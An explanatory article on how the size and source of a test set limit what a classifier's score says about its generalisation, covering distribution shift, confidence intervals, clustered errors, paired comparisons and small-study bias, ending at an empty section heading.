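# How the size and source of a test set limit claims about a classifier's generalisation

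## What does a test score estimate?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might classify an email as spam or not spam, a chest X-ray as pneumonia or no pneumonia, or a video as genuine or fake. To produce a learned classifier, a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs agree well with the correct categories, or labels, that people have given to a collection of examples. The developers then run the trained classifier on labelled examples that were not used in training, count the mistakes and publish a score.

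Readers of a test score mostly want to know how often the classifier will be right on data that nobody has labelled yet. The score can mislead them if the test set is so small that chance affects the result, or if its examples differ in kind from the data on which the classifier will be used. Collecting more examples from the same source reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for the difference in kind.

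### How developers score a classifier

A program that simply stored every training example and looked up its label would score perfectly on the training data and could only guess at anything new, a case that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses to explain why developers need fresh examples. They usually divide their data into three parts. The training algorithm fits the parameters to the training set. The developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the classifier and to adjust the settings that training leaves alone, such as the size of the model. They keep the test set back until the end and use it only to measure the finished product. (The names are not stable. Medical researchers say "validation" for what is here a test.)

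A benchmark is a published test set with a fixed task and metric that many groups use to compare their classifiers. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends. Developers may do as they like with the training set, and their results are ranked by performance on the test set.

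The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. Error is the share it labels incorrectly. When a classifier is meant to detect one category, such as scans with a tumour, the examples in that category are called positives and the rest negatives. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of negatives that it does not flag. Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans, 50 of them with a tumour, and a classifier flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 healthy scans. Its sensitivity is 80%, its specificity 90% and its accuracy 89.5%. A program that labelled every scan healthy would have an accuracy of 95% on the same test set but would detect no tumours.

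Most classifiers first produce a number for each input, and a threshold turns the number into a label. A lower threshold catches more positives but also produces more false alarms. AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. Medical papers often call it the c statistic. A classifier can keep a high AUC on new data and still mislabel much of it, for instance if all the numbers have risen above the old threshold.

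### Error on a sample and error on a distribution

A distribution here means a population of cases together with the process that picks cases from it. It determines the probability of each pair of input and label. A classifier's error on a distribution is the probability that it mislabels a randomly drawn case. Its error on a test set is the number of mislabelled examples divided by n, the number of examples.

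Nobody can directly observe a classifier's true error rate, e, on the distribution of interest. Its error rate on the test set is an estimate of e, and a good one if the test examples are independent random draws from that distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write that this assumption "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning". If it holds, the estimate is right on average, and its typical distance from e is √(e(1 − e)/n) for n test examples. Halving that distance therefore takes four times as many examples.

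The assumption that test examples are independent of one another and of the classifier can fail in more than one way. Ten scans of one patient are not ten independent draws, since a classifier that errs on one will probably err on the others. The choice of classifier may also depend on the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that researchers usually use held-out data more than once. They tune settings on it, and entrants in a competition such as ImageNet (a contest in labelling photographs) test on the same held-out images many times. Each test lets a little information about those images into the next version of the classifier, so the score can overstate how well the classifier will do on new images.

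The test examples may also be random draws from the wrong distribution. The source distribution is the population and collection process from which the test examples came. The target distribution is the data on which the classifier is meant to work, and the claim about generalisation is about this distribution.

### Sampling error and distribution shift

With the two names in place, the distance between what a tester measures and what a user will experience splits into two parts:

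> (target error − test-set error) = (source error − test-set error) + (target error − source error)

The equation adds and subtracts the source error, so it holds for any classifier and any pair of distributions. The bracket containing the test-set error is sampling error, which is zero on average for independent draws and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The other bracket is the effect of distribution shift, meaning any difference between source and target, and it does not depend on n. Either bracket can be positive or negative, since a test set can be unusually hard by chance and a target can be easier than the source.

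Take a classifier that mislabels 5% of cases on its source distribution and 20% on its target. A tester who has only source examples draws 100 of them, or 10,000, or a million, and in each case happens to find exactly 5% errors. The third column below gives the usual 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that it would contain the source error in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. (The formula is rough for the smallest test, which rests on five mistakes.)

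| Source examples | Mistakes | 95% interval | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 4.96% to 5.04% | 20% |

Enlarging a test set drawn from the source narrows the interval around the source's error rate, not the target's. Over many repetitions, the root-mean-square distance between the test-set error and the target error is 15.2 percentage points with 100 source examples and 15.0 with a million. With 100 examples from the target, it would be 4 points. The larger source test is arguably more dangerous than the smaller one, because a reader who sees an error of 5.00% with a margin of 0.04 points has little reason to suspect a problem.

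A classifier's accuracy can differ between two similarly collected test sets by far more than sampling error explains. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers through the same labelling service with the original instructions. With 10,000 new images, sampling error accounts for at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, but the accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 points.

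Recht and colleagues' analysis needs one more term than the equation above. The classifiers' developers had tuned settings on the old test images, so the gap between the old test score and the source error might include optimistic bias from that tuning as well as chance. Recht and colleagues call this bias the adaptivity gap, and conclude from the pattern across many classifiers that it explains little of the fall. They attribute most of the fall to a difference between the old and new distributions, which arose despite their care. Strictly, a "source" therefore includes every decision in the collection process, including how the collectors discarded doubtful images, and usually nobody can specify it exactly.

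### Kinds of shift

Researchers sort shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, while the relation between input and label stays the same. A program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program has never met one.
- **Label shift** is a change in the proportions of the classes, while each class looks as it did before. A program that guesses from symptoms whether a patient has a cold or flu will meet far more flu in winter than in summer, though flu causes the same symptoms in both seasons. Sensitivity and specificity hold steady under a pure label shift, and accuracy generally does not.
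- **Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the same word in an order can call for a different drink depending on where the customer is standing.

A tester can often notice covariate shift without any new labels because the new inputs look unfamiliar, but concept shift may leave no such sign. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Someone with only the unlabelled pictures could not tell that anything had changed, and a classifier with no errors on the source would get everything wrong.

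Source data alone therefore cannot bound target error. A bound also requires some assumption or knowledge about the target, which theoretical work makes explicit. For example, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) seeks to bound the target error by the source error plus a measure of the shift, in a setting where identical inputs may have different labels because of noise or hidden causes. Such a bound is informative only to someone who knows something about the size of the shift.

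Knowing even a little about the target can help estimate a classifier's error there. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of sharp photographs and 32% of blurred ones, wherever the photographs come from. On a source with 90% sharp photographs, its error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. On a target with 40% sharp photographs, it is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 32% = 20%. The classifier and the labels are the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from the mixture of sharp and blurred photographs.

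A tester who knew the target's mixture could have computed the 20% from source examples alone, by giving the blurred ones more weight. Statisticians correct for covariate shift in general this way, weighting each source example by how common its kind is in the target relative to the source. Here a bigger source test set does help, because 100 source photographs contain only about ten blurred ones, too few to estimate the 32% figure. But the correction fails if the relation between input and label has changed too, and it cannot account for a kind of input that the source never contains.

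Often the inputs and their relation to the labels change at the same time. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the resulting change in average performance into two parts. The covariate part is the change from replacing the source's inputs with the target's while keeping the old relation between input and label. The rest is the change from then switching to the new relation. The paper also looks for subgroups in which the loss is concentrated, because a modest average decline can hide a severe one for a minority of cases.

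### Where the test examples come from

Anyone collecting test data has to decide how much variation to allow. Under constrained conditions, the collector fixes or limits it, as in passport photographs, which have a plain background, even light and a face turned to the camera. A medical collector who keeps textbook cases and drops ambiguous ones also constrains the test, though less visibly. Under unconstrained conditions, the collector takes examples as they occur, such as faces in strangers' snapshots. A constrained test is sound for a constrained target, such as a passport gate, but not for a claim about recognising faces in the street.

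*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on scenes from a game engine. The detector did very well on test scenes from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had rendered every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. The book gives no figures and doesn't name the company, so the story illustrates how this kind of failure can happen but isn't evidence of how common it is.

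That test was also internal, meaning that its held-out examples came from the same source as the training data. An external test uses examples from a source that contributed nothing to training. Many papers split one dataset at random and then describe the two parts as independent. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call "independent" a misnomer because both parts come from the same dataset, even though no patient is in both. They advise against the random split altogether. In a small dataset, it leaves too few cases both for building the model and for judging it. In a very large one, there is so little overfitting (fitting of accidental features of the training data) that the held-out part adds nothing new. For internal tests, they prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, in which each portion serves in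 turn as the test set.

In terms of the decomposition, an internal test estimates the source error but not the shift. The textbook describes a start-up, advised by its writers, that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had samples from patients but found it hard to recruit healthy older men, so it asked university students to donate blood for the comparison group. The writers told the company that a classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and much else besides the disease. Any random split of those samples would have put older patients and young students in both halves, so an internal test would have shown the same near-perfect separation.

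An external test gives information only about the shift between the training source and one other place. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a paper on prediction in medicine, counts two common kinds of test as external, one on new patients from the same location at a later time and one on patients from a different location. The later patients are a borderline case under the stricter definition used here, because the same hospital, with the same machines and habits, supplied the training data. The paper argues that a good external result does not justify calling a model "externally valid", and that researchers should instead measure performance across many places and over time.

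Developers who already have data from several sources can start measuring how much a classifier's performance varies between them without collecting more. In a leave-one-source-out test, they train on all sources but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every source. Collins and colleagues recommend this procedure, which they call internal-external cross-validation. It produces a separate score for each hospital, camera or website, and the spread between those scores, after allowing for sampling error, measures the variation between sources.

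## How many test examples are enough?

The number of examples a test needs depends on the claim it has to support. With two equally common categories, a hundred examples are plenty to show that a classifier with 90% accuracy is not guessing. Showing that a new classifier is one percentage point better than an old one usually takes thousands of examples. Both figures account only for sampling error, not for variation between sources.

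### The margin around an accuracy

Write p for a classifier's accuracy on the source distribution, so that 1 − p is its source error. Give each test example a score of 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and 0 if not. The average score is p. A correct example lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it, so the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up. The number of correct labels among n examples therefore has variance np(1 − p), and the share of correct labels, which is that number divided by n, has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the same typical distance that the formula for the error rate gave earlier:

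> standard error of accuracy = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For large n, the share of correct labels is approximately normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean about 95% of the time. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

| Accuracy | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.8 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

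Solving the formula for n gives the number of examples needed for a chosen margin: n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/margin², where p is the accuracy. A margin of one percentage point requires about 1,800 examples at 95% accuracy and 9,600 at 50%.

Some fields have far fewer test examples to work with. Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, studied classifiers that identify blood and tumour cells by how they scatter laser light, where 5 to 25 independent samples per class are typical. They concluded that a good but imperfect classifier usually needs 75 to 100 test samples, which is the minimum for a rough estimate of its performance. They calculated that 90 correct out of 100 gives a 95% interval from 83% to 94%, which in their application ranges from poor to good. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points takes 141 samples. About 20 training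 cells per class had been enough to build a classifier that recognised 90% of white blood cells, so demonstrating that performance took several times as many examples as training the classifier.

### Small tests and near-perfect scores

The tester doesn't know p and must use the observed accuracy instead. For a classifier that gets 95 of 100 examples right, this gives an interval from 90.7% to 99.3%, and both ends are too high. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would get 95 or more right in about 6% of such tests, so 90% is still a reasonable possibility, but the interval excludes it. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99.3% would get 95 or fewer right less than once in a thousand tests, but the interval extends to 99.3%. This happens because the bell curve is symmetrical, while the distribution of the number of correct labels is lopsided when p is close to 1.

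The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every value of p for which the observed accuracy, q, lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from that same p and not from q. The condition is a quadratic inequality in p. With z = 1.96, its solution runs between

> [q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 correct out of 100, Wilson's interval is about 89% to 98%. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the true distribution of the number of correct labels, the binomial, instead of the bell curve. It excludes any p for which the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, or of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. It contains the true accuracy in at least 95% of repeated tests at every n, but it is somewhat too wide.

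| Correct labels | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| 99 of 100 | 97.0% to 101.0% | 94.6% to 99.8% | 94.6% to 99.97% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.2% to 100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the normal approximation by simulation. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies that approximation, and LLMs are large language models.) They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 test sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed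 results, also fell short. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval that initially assumes all accuracies are equally likely both did well.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all accuracies, and the normal interval does much worse when the true accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 examples. When that happens, the interval has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. Adding up the binomial probabilities shows that the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy in only 63% of 100-example tests of this classifier. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works for test sets of thousands. The full title of their paper warns against using it below "a few hundred datapoints", which they worded loosely to avoid suggesting a fixed cut-off. There is little reason to look for a cut-off,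 since Wilson's interval takes no extra effort to compute.

When a classifier makes no mistakes on a test set, the useful figure is an upper bound on its error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest e that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run solves (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A perfect score on 100 examples is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%. Bounding the error rate at 0.1% requires 3,000 examples with no mistakes.

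Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, computed exact binomial bounds for six kinds of classifier on 16 public datasets. Several of the classifiers labelled all 4,062 test examples in a mushroom dataset correctly, and one labelled all 107 in a dataset of glass fragments correctly. The published accuracy would be 100% in both cases. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.09% for the mushrooms and 3.3% for the glass. (Shah and Shanian allowed a 2.5% chance that the bound is wrong, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 3.7.)

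### A guarantee for any accuracy

A tester who has no idea what accuracy to expect can plan with an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its expected value by t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²), whatever the distribution of the scores. Setting this equal to δ, the chance of a miss that the tester will accept, gives

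> n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²)

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and t is 0.01, so n must be at least about 18,400. That is roughly twice what the normal formula requires at 50% accuracy, where the variance is greatest, and ten times what it requires at 95%. Part of the excess is needed for the guarantee to hold at every sample size and every accuracy, and the rest arises because the inequality is loose. Anyone who can roughly estimate the accuracy can use that estimate to reduce the number of examples to label considerably.

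Under the inequality, the required number of examples grows much faster with precision than with confidence. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% roughly doubles the number required, to about 38,000. Halving the margin to half a percentage point at 95% confidence quadruples it, to about 74,000.

### Which examples count

In all these formulas, n is the number of examples in the denominator of the score, which may be far below the size of the test set. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the sensitivity of 80% is calculated from the 50 scans with a tumour, and Wilson's interval with n = 50 is 67% to 89%. The specificity of 90% is calculated from the 950 healthy scans, so its interval is narrower, at 88% to 92%.

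Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five points takes about 246 positive cases. If 5% of scans show a tumour, the tester has to collect about 4,900 scans to find that many. Deliberately adding tumour scans reduces the total needed and doesn't distort the sensitivity, provided the added tumours resemble those that would have turned up anyway. But it does distort the overall accuracy and the share of flagged scans that really show a tumour, because tumours are then more common in the test set than in the clinic. Beleites and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate that share without knowing how common each class is.

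Claims about subgroups are also based on fewer examples. Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, 200 of them over 85. At 95% accuracy, the margin of error is 0.4 points for the whole set and 3.0 points for the over-85s. If 5% of those 200 have the disease, sensitivity in that group is measured on only ten people. If the classifier detects nine of them, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%.

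### Related examples

Related examples, such as several images of one patient or several questions about one passage of text, are worth fewer independent ones than their number suggests. Suppose that each patient contributes m images, and let r be the correlation between the classifier's scores (1 for right, 0 for wrong) on two images of the same patient. The variance of the accuracy then includes a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for every pair of images from one patient. Each image has m − 1 such partners, so the total variance is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. A smaller number of independent images would give the same variance:

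> effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With 1,000 images from 100 patients, m is 10. If the correlation r is 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 180. The margin at 95% accuracy is then 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the images were treated as independent. Taking more images of the same patients hardly helps, because as m grows the effective sample size approaches a limit of the number of patients divided by r, which is 200 here. Adding another 100 patients with ten images each would double the effective sample size.

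In practice, groups differ in size and nobody knows r beforehand. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the correlation from the results. For every pair of questions in the same group, the method multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. It then sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. If questions in a group tend to go right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

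Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, computed both kinds of standard error for the company's language models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions on each passage, and MGSM gives each mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column below divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Effective sample size |
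|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise average. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor guide to precision, and Miller suggests that researchers also publish the number of groups of questions.

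Clustered standard errors still rely on the normal approximation, and in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues their intervals were too narrow when the test sets were small. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate difficulty for each group contained the true accuracy as often as they should. The comparison favoured that model because it had the same structure as the process that generated the simulated data. But it kept most of its lead when they changed the range of true accuracies without adjusting the model to match.

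Related examples cause a different problem when some are in the training set and others in the test set, because they bias the estimate. Beleites and colleagues first tested their cell classifier by splitting the measurements at random, and it recognised 91% of cells from one breast cancer cell line. They then split by patient and laboratory batch, so that no batch was in both sets. The figure fell to 31%, and guessing among the five cell types would give 20%. The first estimate was badly biased, and a confidence interval around it would not have corrected that.

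### Comparing two classifiers

Most test scores are reported alongside a competitor's score. If the two classifiers were tested on different sets, the variances of their accuracies add up, and the smaller test set limits the comparison. Beleites and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a sensitivity of 75%, measured on 25 samples, and a successor that reaches 90%. Even with unlimited test samples for the successor, the chance of demonstrating this improvement would be only 62%.

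Two classifiers can be compared much more precisely when they label the same examples. Examples that both get right, or both get wrong, don't favour either one. Let b be the number of examples that only the new classifier labels correctly, and c the number that only the old one does. The difference in accuracy over n examples is (b − c)/n. If the classifiers are equally accurate, each of these b + c examples is like the toss of a fair coin, and b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). McNemar's test divides b − c by √(b + c). A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 is considered significant because equally accurate classifiers would produce one that extreme less than 5% of the time. When b + c is small, exact coin-toss probabilities are safer.

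The result depends on the disagreement rate, which the two accuracies alone don't determine. Suppose a new classifier gets 91% of 1,000 examples right and the old one 90%. If they disagree on 100 examples, the new one is right on 55 of them and the old one on 45. Equally accurate classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven in more than a third of tests. If they disagree on 20 examples, the split is 15 to 5, and equally accurate classifiers would produce one at least that uneven in about 4% of tests. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only accuracies can't carry out the test. For this reason, Miller asks researchers to publish the paired difference with its standard error.

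Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For a true gain of g and a disagreement rate of d, the standard error of the difference is close to √(d/n). To have 80% power, the gain must exceed the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance by another 0.84, which gives

> n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/g²

For a gain of one percentage point and a disagreement rate of 10%, n is 7.85 × 0.10/0.0001, or about 7,800 examples.

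| True gain | 5% disagreement | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,700 |

A tester can estimate the disagreement rate from a small pilot or from earlier classifiers of the same kind. The rate cannot be smaller than the gain in accuracy. Classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% would disagree on about 17% of examples if their mistakes were unrelated, and on fewer if they tended to make mistakes on the same examples. All these numbers are valid only if the tester chose the two classifiers before seeing any results on the test set, because repeated use of a test set adds a bias that sample-size formulas don't correct.

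Miller works through a similar calculation for language models. On his assumptions, detecting a three-point gain with 80% power takes 969 questions, and he advises makers of new benchmarks to aim for at least 1,000. Language models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so averaging several answers to each question removes some of the noise and reduces the number of questions needed. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. Adding more answers eventually stops helping, because averaging doesn't reduce the noise that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

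### Claims of improvement in medical imaging

Research groups seldom have test sets as large as these calculations require. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. Of these, 126 were about classification and 221 about segmentation, which is marking the parts of an image that belong to a structure such as a tumour. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods and printed the best result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a significance test.

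The median test set in the classification papers had 500 images, and the middle half of the test sets ranged from 98 to 4,970 images. The median gap in accuracy between the best method and the runner-up was one percentage point. According to the table above, a study with 500 test images is very unlikely to detect a true gain of that size unless the two methods agree on almost every image.

For each paper, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. It cannot exceed 50%, because the winner did score higher. The calculation is a Bayesian relative of McNemar's test that starts with no preference between the two methods and updates on how many images each method alone got right. The probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and above 30% for 58% of them. The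 corresponding shares of segmentation papers were lower, at 53% and 25%, although their median test set had only 62 images. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that a segmentation score draws on every pixel, whereas each image in classification contributes a single right or wrong answer.

They also calculated that a test set would need at least 4,000 images, eight times the median, before an observed accuracy gain of 0.01 brought the probability of a false claim below 5%. A group planning a study needs more images than this, because a true gain of one point will show up as less than one point about half the time. To have an 80% chance of passing the same 5% threshold, the group needs more than twice as many.

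The 86% refers only to the 43 classification papers, out of 347 papers in all, that reported accuracy for at least two methods and the size of a separate test set. None of the 43 reported how many images the two methods disagreed on, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it. They trained five types of classifier on 12 other medical tasks and measured how often both classifiers in a pair were right. The median was 67% of images. They assumed this figure for every paper where it was arithmetically possible, and the nearest possible value for the rest.

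This assumption is pessimistic for accurate classifiers. Two methods with accuracies of 91% and 90% must both be right on at least 81% of images, so 81% is the closest possible value to 67%. At 81%, the methods never get the same image wrong, but real classifiers usually share some mistakes. The same problem affects any pair whose average accuracy is above 83.5%. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with values of 47% and 83% and reached the same conclusion. But for pairs with an average accuracy above 91.5%, all three values lead to the same assumption of no shared mistakes, so the repetition doesn't test whether the conclusion depends on the value chosen.

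For a typical paper with 500 images and accuracies of 91% and 90%, assuming that the two methods share no mistakes implies 95 disagreements and a false-claim probability of about 30%. With 25 disagreements the probability would be about 16%, and with nine it would still be slightly above 5%. It falls below the 5% threshold only if the methods disagree on fewer than 2% of the images. The 86% may therefore be too high, and the share of papers above 30% is more doubtful still, but the main finding that a one-point gain on 500 images is weak evidence of a better method still holds. The evidence would be weaker if some patients contributed several images or if results were published selectively, because the calculation accounts for neither.

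### Testing on part of a benchmark

Running a large model on every question in a benchmark can be expensive, so some researchers look for a small subset that gives nearly the same score. They call this benchmark compression. It is compatible with the demand for thousands of examples because the subset only has to reproduce the score on the full benchmark, which is itself a finite sample.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used 70 benchmarks to compare methods of choosing a subset of questions. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from a random fifth of the questions differed from the full score by 2.1 points on average, and scores from a random fiftieth differed by 7.4 points. Random choice did about as well as most of the elaborate methods and much better than some, but a few random draws gave very inaccurate scores. Ling and colleagues attribute these errors to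 the similarity between models. Modern models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together, and averaging over more models doesn't cancel the error.

The paper's own method, BestRand, reduces the risk of drawing an unrepresentative subset. It takes a random pool of questions four times as large as the intended subset and runs five inexpensive models on the pool. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. With a fifth of the questions, BestRand lowered the average error on text benchmarks from 2.1 points to 1.7. This gain is modest, and the main benefit is that large errors become rarer.

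As a subset grows to include the whole benchmark, the gap between its score and the full score shrinks to zero, but the full benchmark's own sampling error remains. If a model has 80% accuracy on a benchmark of 1,000 independent questions, its score on a random 200 of them has a standard error of 2.5 points around the full score. Perfect compression would remove that error, but the full score would still have a standard error of 1.3 points around the model's accuracy on the source distribution.

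Ling and colleagues also report that BestRand had the lowest error in five tests of "out-of-distribution" performance. These tests used new models, which came from different families, were released later, or scored higher or lower than the models used to choose the subset. The questions still came from the same benchmarks, so a good result is evidence that the subset will keep reproducing the benchmark's score for future models, but not evidence of how any model will do on data from outside the benchmark.

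## Why do small studies report higher accuracy than large ones?

In research on diagnosing psychiatric disorders from brain scans, published accuracies fall as studies get bigger. Sampling error alone should not cause this, because it makes the score of a small test too low about as often as too high. Training set size should have the opposite effect, because a small study has fewer examples to train on, which should make its classifier a little worse.

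*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu, who correlated sample size with accuracy across published studies. The correlation was −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where 0 means no linear trend and −1 means that accuracy falls in a perfect straight line as sample size grows. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* (Vieira, Gong and colleagues, 2019) reports −0.41 for established schizophrenia and, after one study was excluded as an outlier, −0.59 for first-episode psychosis. The strongest correlation comes from autism research. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) reports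 −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size across 55 studies with a median of 80 participants.

Researchers may be publishing only their lucky results. Information about the test examples may be leaking into training. Or the problem may be easier in small studies because their patients are more alike.

### One large dataset cut into small studies

Flint and colleagues started with scans of 2,240 people from two German studies of depression and randomly excluded some to leave 934 patients and 934 healthy people. They reduced each scan to 58,255 numbers describing the grey matter at different points in the brain. They then trained a linear support-vector machine, a standard algorithm that separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It was 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

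They next imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples at every size from 4 to 150. In one experiment, the whole study was small, and they used cross-validation with one scan left out at a time. In another, only the training set was small, and they tested every classifier on the same 300 scans. In the last, only the test set was small, and they tested a single classifier, trained on 1,254 scans, on small subsets drawn from 300 others. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracies at two sizes.

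| What was small | 20 scans | 100 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data together | 10% to 95% | 35% to 81% |
| Training set only | 32% to 69% | 51% to 70% |
| Test set only | 35% to 95% | 51% to 79% |

A large test set removed the very high scores, even when the classifier had learned from only 20 scans, whereas a large training set did not. Training on too few scans did lower the classifiers' true accuracy somewhat. Flint and colleagues write that performance stopped improving at about 30 training scans, although their supplementary tables show average accuracy still rising from 61% at 30 scans to 64% at 100.

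The wide spread in accuracy does not depend on the brain scans. A dummy classifier that guessed at random scored between 15% and 85% on test sets of 20. Flint and colleagues also tried 48 combinations of algorithm and preprocessing and got similar results.

In the experiment, shrinking the whole study spread the scores out but did not raise their average, which was 59% with 150 scans, 60% with 100 and 56% with 20. For small studies to report higher accuracy than large ones, something else has to remove the low scores.

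### A 13% risk or a 4% risk?

Flint and colleagues report that a classifier tested on 100 scans still had a 13% chance of scoring 70% or more. Under the binomial distribution, a classifier with a true accuracy of 61% would have only about a 4% chance of scoring that high on 100 independent scans.

Average accuracy was 66% on the test subsets, which were all drawn from the same 300 scans, and 61% on a separate group of roughly the same size. Most of this difference arose because the 300 scans happened to be easy to classify, and drawing a thousand subsets from them could not correct that. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about four, and a five-point gap could easily arise by chance.

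The 13% also seems to count only scores above 70%, not exactly 70%. With ten scans, the supplementary table gives the same probability for reaching 50% as for reaching 55%, which makes sense only if five out of ten does not count as reaching 50%. If the classifier gets 66% of a pool of 300 scans right, drawing 100 of them gives a 12% chance of a score above 70%, close to the reported figure. If its true accuracy is 61% and each test uses fresh scans, the chance is about 2.5%. The reported risk is therefore too high for a 61% classifier, but the conclusion about small test sets still holds.

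### The 2018 depression competition

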